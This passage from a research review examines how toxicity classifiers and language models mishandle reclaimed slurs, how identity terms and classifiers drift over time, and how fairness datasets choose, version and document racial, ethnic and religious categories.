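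One classifier, which helps filter training text for the Dolma collection, marked 7.81% of the harmless examples (about 266) as toxic. The other, a version of HateBERT, marked 31.16% (about 1,061). Reclaimed slurs received the highest scores, as did some examples with "throw shade" (to insult someone subtly) and "drag family", terms that come from drag culture and have roots in Black and Latino communities.

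The dataset contains no abusive examples, so it cannot show which classifier is better overall. A program that never flagged anything would score a perfect 0%. Veloso and colleagues also did not report a rate for comparable slang from other groups, so the 31.16% error rate does not measure a gap between groups. Both classifiers are also small and old by current standards. The result still shows that a blocklist of slurs would be a poor guide to which queer speech is at risk of being wrongly flagged, because phrases such as "drag family" would not be on it.

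### How far group members agree

Chance and colleagues asked 21 annotators from networks for Black people, queer people and women in AI to judge 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (a slur for gay men) and the b-word (a slur for women). For each post, an annotator decided whether the use was derogatory and whether a moderation system should report it, first assuming that the post's author belonged to the group the slur targets and then assuming that the author did not.

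The table gives the annotators' agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The last two columns give the average absolute difference between Perspective's score for attacks on identity and the share of annotators who would report the post.

| Slur | Agreement: derogatory? | Agreement: report a member? | Agreement: report an outsider? | Gap with Perspective, member | Gap with Perspective, outsider |
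|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b-word | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| f-word | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| n-word | 0.19 | 0.17 | −0.06 | 0.42 | 0.14 |

Agreement is low in every case, since researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.8. The −0.06 may be misleading, because alpha, like kappa, can be near zero when almost everyone gives the same answer, and nearly all annotators may have wanted to report an outsider who used the n-word. The small gap between the annotators and Perspective in that row fits this explanation, since Perspective gave every post with the n-word a score of at least 0.40. Perspective's scores are close to Black annotators' judgements of outsiders but far from their judgements of other Black people.

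Chance and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in personal history, and their interviews support this. Annotators also had to judge the posts without seeing a profile, photograph or earlier messages, and two of them read the same joke about lemonade differently because only one thought of Beyoncé's album. The group is too small and specialised to represent any of the three communities, but because agreement was low even among such similar people, a wider sample is unlikely to agree much more.

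### Language models as judges of reclaimed slurs

Perspective's operator is retiring it, and platforms are replacing it with language models. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four general models, including GPT-4o, and four systems built for moderation on the same 300 posts. They labeled each use as reclaimed or derogatory by the annotators' majority vote, then measured each system's agreement with that label.

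For the three slurs together, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so always answering "reclaimed" would be right about 59% of the time. Only two systems did better, both with extra instructions. WildGuard, one of the moderation systems, flagged every reclaimed use, but the test used it outside its intended purpose, which is to detect harmful requests to chatbots.

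The systems did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word, and Chance and Chang conclude that the failures affect Black users most. Disagreement among the annotators whose majority vote set the correct answers may also explain this pattern. When Chance and colleagues combined the two kinds of reclamation, agreement among annotators was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word, the same order as the systems' results. When annotators agree no more than chance, their majority vote is close to random, and no system can reliably predict it. Perspective's high scores for the n-word are better evidence of harm to Black users than these kappas.

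Under the basic instructions, the models also answered a different question from the annotators. The annotators assumed that the author belonged to the group, while the models received only the post. A second set of instructions defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory" and told the models to assume a group member wrote the post. Scores rose for GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but fell for Llama 3. Because the definitions and the assumption were added together, the test cannot show which of them affected the scores.

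ShieldGemma, another moderation system, received only a sentence stating that reclaimed language does not break the rules. Its F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang attribute the gain to this general drop rather than to a better ability to tell the two apart, and they warn that the drop makes real abuse easier to miss. The models in this audit are well behind the best systems of late 2026, which may read context better but would still lack information about the author's identity.

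### Value lock

A classifier trained on one year's labels keeps scoring a word by that year's connotations until someone retrains it. Chien, McKee and colleagues (2024), in *Recourse for Reclamation*, argue that toxicity scoring can thus "value-lock" cultural norms and obstruct reclamation. Perspective defines toxic language partly as language "likely to make someone leave a discussion", an effect that depends on who is in the discussion and when.

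The argument is strongest when filtering changes how people use a word. Reclamation requires members of a group to use a slur in public, where others can see that the use is friendly. Suppose a platform in 1990 had used a filter trained on text from 1985. It would have removed many of Queer Nation's slogans, and fewer people would have seen the new use. If developers then collected training data from the filtered platform, the next classifier would have had few friendly examples to learn from. Dolma used a toxicity classifier to select training text, which shows how such a loop could arise today, though Veloso and colleagues did not test whether it has.

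Franzese and colleagues warn that language models tend to treat words that are offensive today as if they had always been offensive. To reduce this tendency, they gave the model only dictionary definitions, without the word itself. Without such a precaution, an automatic filter for old documents could remove a respectful 1950s article about "handicapped" children.

Chien and colleagues propose giving users some control over which replies a chatbot hides as toxic. Their chatbot always hid replies with a toxicity score of 0.7 or more. For scores between 0.35 and 0.7, it offered a preview and asked whether to allow similar language in future. They tested it with 30 colleagues at Google DeepMind, three of whom failed an attention check. Participants chose to see every reply they were offered and allowed the language in future 68% of the time. Average usability rose from 58.9 to 66.8 out of 100,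 although people found it hard to change what the chatbot wrote.

The researchers did not ask about participants' identities, so the trial does not show whether the system helps people who reclaim slurs. The system also suits a private conversation better than a public forum. A user who accepts a slur in her own chat affects nobody else, but on a forum, the person who allows the word may not be the person it targets.

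### When the speaker is unknown

The n-word has a friendly and a hostile use at the same time, and the difference often depends on who is speaking, so retraining a classifier every month would not remove the moderator's main difficulty. Dorn and colleagues note that it is sometimes impossible to establish who the speaker is. In the volunteer check for *SLAyiNG*, agreement was only 0.22 on whether an author belonged to the group, compared with 0.66 on whether the passage was harmful.

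A platform could ask users to state their race or sexuality, but some would refuse, some would be in danger if the information leaked, and abusive users could lie. It could instead guess from a profile or writing style, but that is ascription and would be prone to the same errors. Suppose 1,000 posts contain a slur, of which 700 are friendly uses by members of the group it targets and 300 are attacks. If the moderator cannot tell them apart, removing all the posts would take down 700 harmless ones, and allowing them all would leave up 300 attacks, even if the moderator had an updated definition of the word.

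Some posts contain clues to the author's identity. Dorn and colleagues turned 109 tweets by non-binary users into templates, inserted eight different slurs, and had six transgender or non-binary annotators rate how harmful each text would be if written by a member of the group the slur targets and if written by an outsider. Five language models then rated the same texts. They did worst on texts that suggested the author was a member, with F1 scores of 0.24 or less. Harmful posts are rarer among these texts, which alone lowers F1, so the scores exaggerate the difference in skill. But the models improved little even when the researchers told them the author's identity and asked them to reason step by step.

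Value lock is therefore a good explanation of errors with a word such as "queer", whose friendly sense most readers now recognise, and newer training data should help reduce those errors. When only members of a group have reclaimed a word, who uses it matters more than when they use it. But knowing the speaker doesn't settle every case, since Chance and colleagues' annotators disagreed even when they assumed the author belonged to their own group.

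### Classifiers and later texts

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from each year between 2017 and 2022. Most models' F1 scores for hateful posts fell over the period, while their scores for harmless posts rose. GPT-4o's score for hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60. The researchers suggest that models rely on older associations, as with "gammon", a word for ham that became a British political insult.

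The mix of posts offers a simpler explanation for most of the decline. One model, FLAN-T5-small, never correctly identified a hateful post, apparently because it called everything harmless. For such a model, the F1 score for harmless posts depends only on the share of posts that are harmless:

F1 = 2 × harmless share ÷ (1 + harmless share)

Its scores of 0.67 in 2017 and 0.83 in 2022 imply that the hateful share fell from about 50% to 29%. When hateful posts become rarer, false alarms make up more of what a model flags, so F1 falls even if the model recognises hate equally well. GPT-4o's 2017 scores imply that it caught about 81% of hateful posts and wrongly flagged 31% of harmless ones. With those same rates and the 2022 share of hateful posts, its F1 would have been about 0.63. The fall in the hateful share therefore explains about 0.13 of the 0.16 drop, so changes in language can explain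 little of it.

In a second experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues kept the mix constant. They replaced a word in each of 341 sentences with a recently coined word with the same meaning, so the correct answer should not have changed. Six of the 20 models changed their answer in more than 10% of cases, and GPT-4o did so in 9%. This is clearer evidence that new vocabulary affects classifiers, although most of the new words, such as "doomscrolling", are unrelated to identity.

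### Did the model change, or the word?

A classifier's results can change between years because developers have retrained it. Perspective's operators retrained it repeatedly without publicly archiving each version. When Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues used a newer version to rescore the language models in HELM, a widely used benchmark, the models' ranking changed (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). Results can also change because people now judge an identity word differently. Di Bonaventura and colleagues cite research showing that some terms for Asian people became more offensive during the coronavirus pandemic.

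A researcher can separate the two causes by keeping the sentences fixed and saving the classifier and the human ratings from each date. Suppose disabled people rated 1,000 sentences containing "handicapped" as acceptable or offensive in 2016, and a similar group rated the same sentences in 2026. The table uses invented figures to show how often each classifier disagrees with each set of ratings.

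| Classifier | Errors against 2016 ratings | Errors against 2026 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 version | 10% | 25% |
| 2026 version | 18% | 9% |

Both the word's connotations and the model changed. The 2016 classifier is the same program in both columns, so the rise in its errors from 10% to 25% must come from the ratings. The two versions of the model also give different results against the same ratings. Comparing each classifier only with the ratings of its own year would hide both changes, because errors fall only from 10% to 9%. A benchmark that still used the 2016 ratings would show the newer version getting worse, from 10% to 18%, although its results had shifted with people's judgements.

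The researcher also needs to know how much ratings vary by chance. If two halves of the 2016 group disagree on 15% of the sentences, a difference of that size between 2016 and 2026 is weak evidence that the word's connotations changed. If agreement is as low as Chance and colleagues found, each sentence would need many raters. The 2016 and 2026 groups should also be similar in age, education and language, since a change in who answers can look like a change in opinion, as with "Latinx".

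Fixed sentences do not show whether people have begun using the word in new settings. To find out, the researcher can run the saved 2016 classifier on posts collected in 2026, and check that the share of abusive posts is the same as before or adjust for the difference. Both methods require the 2016 classifier, and old versions of Perspective will soon be unavailable unless its operator releases them. A language model cannot supply the missing 2016 ratings afterwards because it tends to rate old words by present standards.

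## Should categories be fixed, revised or abandoned?

Converting old records and re-rating old words both leave a set of categories in place. Some researchers argue that the categories are part of the problem.

### The case against fixed categories

Benthall and Haynes (2019), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, make this argument about race in the United States. It has three premises and a conclusion:

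1. Institutions created racial categories, and they created them as ranks, with white people at the top.
2. When people use the categories to decide who lives, studies and works where, the ranks persist.
3. Fairness datasets use the same categories and treat each person's category as a fixed trait.
4. Fairness work can therefore strengthen the divisions it is meant to reduce.

They call this *reifying* race, which means treating a product of society as if it were a natural fact.

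American citizenship law supports the claim that institutions made the categories. From 1790, only a "free white person" could become a citizen by naturalization, so judges had to decide who was white. In 1922 the Supreme Court turned down Takao Ozawa, who was born in Japan, because he was not Caucasian. A year later it turned down Bhagat Singh Thind, who was born in Amritsar, on the grounds that he was Caucasian but not white. Thind was a Sikh, but the case describes him as a "high-caste Hindu" because Americans then called anyone from India a Hindu.

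Benthall and Haynes describe a cycle that keeps the racial ranks in place. People assign one another to races, and segregation then puts the races in different neighbourhoods, schools and jobs. These offer unequal chances, and the unequal results make the races look like naturally different kinds of people. A person's circumstances may also affect their racial label. One study that Benthall and Haynes cite found that Americans' recorded race could change after they went to prison or received welfare, although critics attribute this to measurement error. In Hungary, people of mixed descent were more likely to identify as Roma when they were short of money.

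The philosopher Ian Hacking called a similar process "making up people". People learn how others classify them and change their behaviour or their view of themselves, and the classifiers then adjust the category to fit. "Hispanic" may be an example, since the word became more familiar after the government adopted it. Hanna and colleagues draw the hopeful conclusion from Hacking that if a category could have been different, people can demand that it change.

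In *Sorting Things Out*, Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star compare classifications to infrastructure, which people rarely notice until it fails. One of their examples is apartheid South Africa, where the government registered everyone's race. In 1966 officials reclassified Sandra Laing, a schoolgirl with two white parents, as "Coloured", and the next year they changed her back. The race field in the Broward County records similarly went unnoticed. Hanna and colleagues counted about 700 citations of ProPublica's article, yet nobody had established how the county assigned race.

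Benthall and Haynes's history is convincing, but their argument is weaker when they extend it from courts and segregated schools to fairness datasets. A ruling on Thind's race decided whether he could be a citizen, but a column in an audit is seldom used to make decisions about the people in it. They also do not measure whether fairness research makes anyone more likely to see race as natural. Their argument fits some groups better than others. Many Sikh campaigners, for example, want an official category because they believe not having one harms them.

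Benthall and Haynes do not recommend ignoring race. COMPAS did not use race as an input, but its scores still differed between Black and white defendants. They argue that designers risk reproducing inequality if they ignore race and reifying race if they record it.

### Groups found by an algorithm

Their proposed way out is to have an algorithm find segregated groups without using racial labels:

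1. Describe each person with yes-or-no features related to race, namely physical appearance (perhaps taken from photographs), social class and national origin.
2. Combine the features of everyone in a neighbourhood into an average.
3. Find the mix of features that varies most between neighbourhoods, using a standard technique called principal component analysis.
4. Score each person on that mix and divide people into two groups at a cutoff.
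5. Use the two groups in place of race when testing or correcting a system.

A second version uses pairs of people who are connected in a social network instead of neighbourhoods.

An invented city has two neighbourhoods. In the north, 90% of residents have dark skin and 60% have low incomes. In the south, the figures are 10% and 40%. The neighbourhoods differ by 80 percentage points in skin colour and 20 in income, so a method that weights traits by these differences gives dark skin a weight of 4 and low income a weight of 1. Dark-skinned people then score 4 or 5 and light-skinned people 0 or 1, so a cutoff of 2.5 divides people by skin colour. If the differences were swapped, the same method would divide people by income.

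The groups therefore follow local patterns of segregation and can change with them, but they also depend on the features the designer supplies. None of the three kinds of feature covers religion, so the method could overlook a mostly Jewish neighbourhood whose residents look like people in nearby areas, earn as much and were born in the same country.

Benthall and Haynes had not built or tested the method. They suggest checking it by comparing the groups it produces with racial labels, which would require the labels the method is meant to avoid. A mismatch would also be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the method had missed racial inequality or that it had found a kind of discrimination nobody had named, which they would count as a benefit.

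### Reasons to record race

Hanna and colleagues agree with most of this criticism but reject the solution. People sort one another by race in daily life, so an employer who turns away a Black applicant is reacting to the applicant's perceived race, not to a group an algorithm derived from housing patterns. Groups based on housing may also be a poor guide to how race works in policing, schools or hiring. Hanna and colleagues expect people to interpret the new groups as races anyway, as customers do with genetic ancestry results despite geneticists' warnings.

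An auditor who wants to measure racial discrimination usually has to record race. Hanna and colleagues describe one exception, a study by Rashida Richardson and colleagues of 13 US jurisdictions that used software to predict crime. In nine of them, the software took in data that the police had produced while under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. That is reason enough to distrust the predictions without comparing them by race. But investigators who suspect racially biased policing generally still need to know the race of the people officers stopped.

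Race also has several dimensions, and Hanna and colleagues recommend measuring more than one where possible. Their table, adapted from Wendy Roth's work, matches each dimension to the research it suits. A shortened version follows.

| Dimension | How to measure it | What it can help study |
|---|---|---|
| Identity in a person's own words | Open question | Voting, social networks |
| Box a person ticks | Fixed list of options | Population change, disease rates |
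| Race that others see at first glance | Observer's first impression | Racial profiling |
| Race that others infer from contact | Observer's judgement after hearing an accent or surname | Discrimination in housing and at work |
| Race a person believes others see | "What race do most people think you are?" | Perceived discrimination |
| Physical features | Skin colour, hair texture and so on | Discrimination, criminal justice |

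The difference between a first glance and later contact matters for Jews and Sikhs. A man called Cohen may attract no attention in the street but be refused a flat when he gives the landlord his name. A Sikh in a turban stands out at once, and some strangers will take him for a Muslim, as Balbir Singh Sodhi's killer may have done. In a study of street harassment, "perceived as Muslim" would be a useful label for him even though he is not Muslim.

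Every extra question makes a form longer and gives people another chance to leave a blank. A study by Howell and Emerson, cited by Hanna and colleagues, may help researchers who can ask only one question. It compared five ways of measuring race in the United States and found that a self-reported measure with five categories explained the most variation in income, housing and health. Because the study tested how well each measure predicts inequality, it doesn't show that self-report is the right choice for studying how strangers treat people.

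### The case for stable categories

Keeping the same categories, even imperfect ones, lets researchers follow a trend. If an auditor reports on "Asian" applicants one year and on "South Asian" and "East Asian" applicants the next, readers cannot tell whether the system has become fairer to Asian applicants overall unless the auditor also publishes the combined figure.

Legal tests require particular categories too. The main US law against age discrimination in employment protects workers aged 40 and over. Wang criticises a popular evaluation of language models that compares people over 60 with those under 60, a division that does not match the law. An auditor with only those two groups could not tell how a system treats the workers the law covers.

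More detailed categories can lead to people being left out of a legally required audit. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools but, as Wang notes, lets auditors leave out any category with less than 2% of the data. If a category with 3% of applicants is split into two equal groups, each has 1.5%, and the auditor may leave out both. Reporting the old category alongside the new ones would prevent this.

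A label can stay the same while the group it covers changes, as happened with the multiracial count in 2020. Keeping a category stable requires keeping both its name and the rules for assigning people to it.

### The case for living datasets

The opposite policy is to keep revising. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) describes living datasets, whose creators continually add examples and remove outdated or incorrect ones. Revision makes it harder for developers to tune a model to one fixed test, as *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) had already pointed out. It also keeps the data current. This second benefit matters more for identity terms, because a fixed list would keep its first year's vocabulary even after usage had changed.

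In practice, a living dataset may change very little. *Multilingual Holistic Bias* (2023) reports that HolisticBias has more than 600 descriptors and over 472,000 sentences, only about 3% more sentences than in 2022. Also in 2023, Esiobu and colleagues suggested a new version that would group the descriptors better by demographic. When the software index Ecosyste.ms checked the dataset's public code repository in November 2024, the last change was from August. The repository also holds other projects, so the word list itself may have gone unchanged for longer.

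Libraries and archives have more experience with vocabularies that change. Homosaurus (2022), a vocabulary of LGBTQ+ terms, has numbered releases with lists of what is new. Version 3.2, from June 2022, added terms including "Arab lesbians" and "Aboriginal Australian queer people". Europeana's *DE BIAS Vocabulary EN*, which helps archives find biased language in their records, covers ethnicity and ethnoreligious identity. Its editors drew on more than 100 glossaries and publications and on advice from under-represented groups. They describe the entries as a record of the debate at the time of publication and plan to update them.

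Somebody has to decide which changes to accept. A code repository like the one for HolisticBias suits programmers better than community groups such as the committee of a Sikh temple. Europeana's *DE BIAS vocabulary editorial guidelines* include fields for the source of each suggestion and for who added it, so a reader who disagrees with an entry can at least find out where it came from.

### Comparing two versions

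Revision can make scores from different years impossible to compare. The clearest evidence comes from outside fairness research, in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026), which examines τ²-bench, a test of customer-service AI agents. Its maintainers had changed the grading criteria for 14 of 50 airline tasks. Applying the new criteria to 800 recorded attempts by four older models changed 77 results, some from fail to pass and others from pass to fail. Two of the models swapped places in the ranking, although their behaviour had not changed.

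The changes in the four models' scores ranged from −7 to +2.5 points, so no single correction could have converted the old scores into the new ones. A bias dataset that moves terms between axes or relabels sentences could have the same problem.

Version numbers at least tell readers which scores they can compare. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, puts each correction in a new dated release instead of editing an old one, and compares results only within one release. *Maintaining MTEB* (2025) describes separate version numbers for the tasks, data, models and code in a benchmark of text-search and similar tools. In a fairness study, separate version numbers would show whether a score changed after a revision to the word list, the templates or the toxicity classifier.

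Fairness datasets need a stricter versioning rule than some other benchmarks. *EvEMTBench* (2026), a benchmark for software that protects power grids, requires a new version whenever the labels or the list of classes change, but additions such as a new grid can leave old results valid. In a fairness dataset, adding one descriptor to an axis can change the average for every other group on that axis, so any change to an axis should give its averages a new version number. Results for a single pair, such as "Jewish" and "Catholic", could keep the old number.

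Individual labels need dates as well. Benthall and Haynes recommend recording who assigned each racial label, when, and in what circumstances. Wang adds that labels go out of date in different ways, because age changes predictably, gender can change unpredictably, and race depends on context. Researchers can use the date to decide whether to ask again. Entries in a word list could also be dated, as in "handicapped: reviewers advised against this term in 2022", so that a later reviewer can disagree.

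Researchers can connect two versions of a dataset by scoring the same models on both. Suppose a higher score means more bias, and an old model scores 30 on the old word list and 36 on the revised one, while a new model scores 33 on the revised list. The new model is 3 points better on the revised list, but comparing its 33 with the old model's 30 on the old list would suggest that bias had grown.

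A revision can affect models differently, as the τ²-bench results show, so one shared model is not enough. Maintainers also need to score the shared models when they release the revision, because companies withdraw old models. They should check the rescoring too. In another τ²-bench rerun, the software left out some of the tools that the recorded sessions had used. Four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, and the program printed them like any other result.

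### Choosing axes by context

Versioning still assumes that one list of groups can serve every study. Wang disputes this and argues that anyone who applies a method designed for one axis of identity to another should explain why it fits. One benchmark that Wang criticises applied every stereotype to every group. It therefore counted "Asians should not be in the STEM fields" as a stereotype, although the usual stereotype is that Asians are good at maths. Another evaluation tests whether models' answers about loans, adoptions and dates differ by age, gender and race. Unlike refusing someone a loan because of gender, choosing whom to date by gender usually isn't discrimination.

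As a worked case, Wang considers a chatbot that teaches introductory algebra:

- For gender, the auditor might check that the chatbot treats students alike and that its word problems do too.
- For race, identical treatment may be the wrong goal, because word problems that fit a student's culture and language can help them learn.
- For age, the chatbot should keep its content suitable for teenagers without talking down to adults.
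- Learning ability is probably the most important axis, while sexual orientation and marital status may not be worth testing.

The right category for an overlapping term can also depend on context. An auditor should treat "Jewish" as a religion when testing software that schedules leave around religious holidays. Ethnicity is the better category for software that screens job applicants by name, since a surname is weak evidence of belief.

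The best way to count people who fit several groups may depend on the categories. Wang suggests that counting a multiracial person in two racial groups may be informative, while counting a non-binary person as both a man and a woman could be harmful. Counting a Jewish person under both religion and ethnicity is closer to the multiracial case, because both labels can be true.

Wang presents this approach as a way to keep the number of groups manageable, but an auditor who leaves out an axis will not find bias on it. The four axes in the algebra example, which Wang says are not exhaustive, do not include religion. If the chatbot kept giving Jewish surnames to the moneylenders in its problems about interest, an audit of those four axes could miss it. A quick check across many groups, followed by detailed tests on the axes that matter most, would reduce this risk.

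### A form for documenting categories

Designers can write down their reasons for whichever categories they choose. Mickel (2024) offers a form for this, called CIRCSheets, in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*. Its 25 questions cover the categories, how people are placed in them, the cultural setting, multiracial people, ethnic groups that include several races, and the background of the designers and annotators.

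Mickel trained six simple models on the Broward County records to predict reoffending. None used race as an input, but each learned from a different mix of racial groups. For example, two of the mixes would fit the description "white and non-white", but only one included people recorded as "Other". Overall accuracy stayed between 67.4% and 68.0%, but the share of Hispanic reoffenders whom the models identified ranged from 35.6% to 46.7%.

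Those percentages match a test group of just 45 Hispanic reoffenders, of whom the models identified between 16 and 21. A difference of five people is weak evidence that the mix matters. Documentation is useful whether or not the mix matters, because a reader who sees only "non-white" cannot know whom the label covers.

The sample below applies shortened versions of some of Mickel's questions to the word "Jewish" in an invented set of English template sentences. Her form has no question about religion, so the last three rows are additions.

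| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which categories do you use, and why? | "Jewish" is on the religion and ethnicity axes because it can name either. |
| How do ethnic groups fit into the racial categories? | "Jewish" is not on the race axis. Jews can be of any race. |
| Whom could the categories hide? | Secular Jews, converts and Jews of colour, because the sentences say only "Jewish". |
| Who decides a person's category? | Nobody. The dataset classifies words, not people. |
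| How could the information be incomplete? | A model may take "a Jewish man" in either sense, and the score does not show which. |
| Will the categories work in another culture? | Not without changes. In Israel, for example, Jews are the majority. |
| Whom did you consult? | One synagogue group and one secular Jewish society, in March 2026. |
| Which other religious groups are also on the ethnicity axis? | Sikhs, Druze and Yazidis, under the same written rule. |
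| What is the comparison set? | Ten other religions and 14 other ethnicities, with separate scores. Totals count "Jewish" once. |
| What has changed since the last version? | Version 2.0 added the ethnicity entry, so ethnicity averages from version 1.0 are not comparable. |

A form like this cannot recover information that nobody kept. When Mickel completed one for the Broward County records, she had to answer "unclear" or "unknown" to several questions, including who had decided each defendant's race. Documentation also cannot separate groups that a dataset has merged. Readers can learn from a note that "white" includes Middle Eastern people, but they still cannot calculate an error rate for that group.

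Designers can complete the form and still choose badly. Mickel warns that the form will be less useful if people treat it as one more checklist. She discussed it with scholars of Black studies, Latinx studies and sociology and tried it on one dataset herself, but this does not show whether it would change other designers' decisions.

### Free text and methods without lists

Dataset designers could let people describe themselves instead of choosing from fixed options. A person could then write "secular Jew", "half Jewish" or "Sikh by family, not by faith", none of which fits neatly into a tick-box. Hanna and colleagues list an open question as the way to measure racial identity, the first dimension in their table.

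Researchers still have to sort free-text answers into groups to calculate each group's error rate. If 40 people write "Jewish", 12 "Ashkenazi", 9 "half Jewish" and 5 "Israeli", the group has anywhere from 40 to 66 members, depending on whom the researcher includes. The person who codes the answers now makes that decision instead of the person who designs the form, and respondents cannot see it. The Census Bureau's treatment of "Argentinian" as a second race shows how much such coding can matter.

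A strong advantage of free text is that researchers who keep the original answers can apply new categories to old records directly, instead of estimating them through bridging. Keeping the answers also creates a privacy risk, since an unusual description may identify the person who wrote it. And people may not write down an identity that they would have ticked from a list, which is one reason the census's ethnicity count for Jews is probably too low.

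Other methods avoid term lists. Benthall and Haynes propose looking for segregated groups. An auditor can also have a program collect similar cases in which a system made many errors, then read them to see what they have in common. This could reveal a problem that no designer had thought to test for, such as errors with people who have two surnames.

The main objection to using clusters instead of listed categories is that omissions become harder to see. Anyone can search StereoSet's published list and find that "Sikh" is missing, but a set of clusters has no such list. Suppose a system makes errors on 500 of 10,000 customers, and that 50 of the customers are Sikhs, 20% of whom are affected. They account for only ten errors, too few to form an obvious cluster, even though their error rate is four times the average. An auditor who found no cluster of Sikhs would need to know which customers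 are Sikhs to tell whether the system treats them well or the method missed them.
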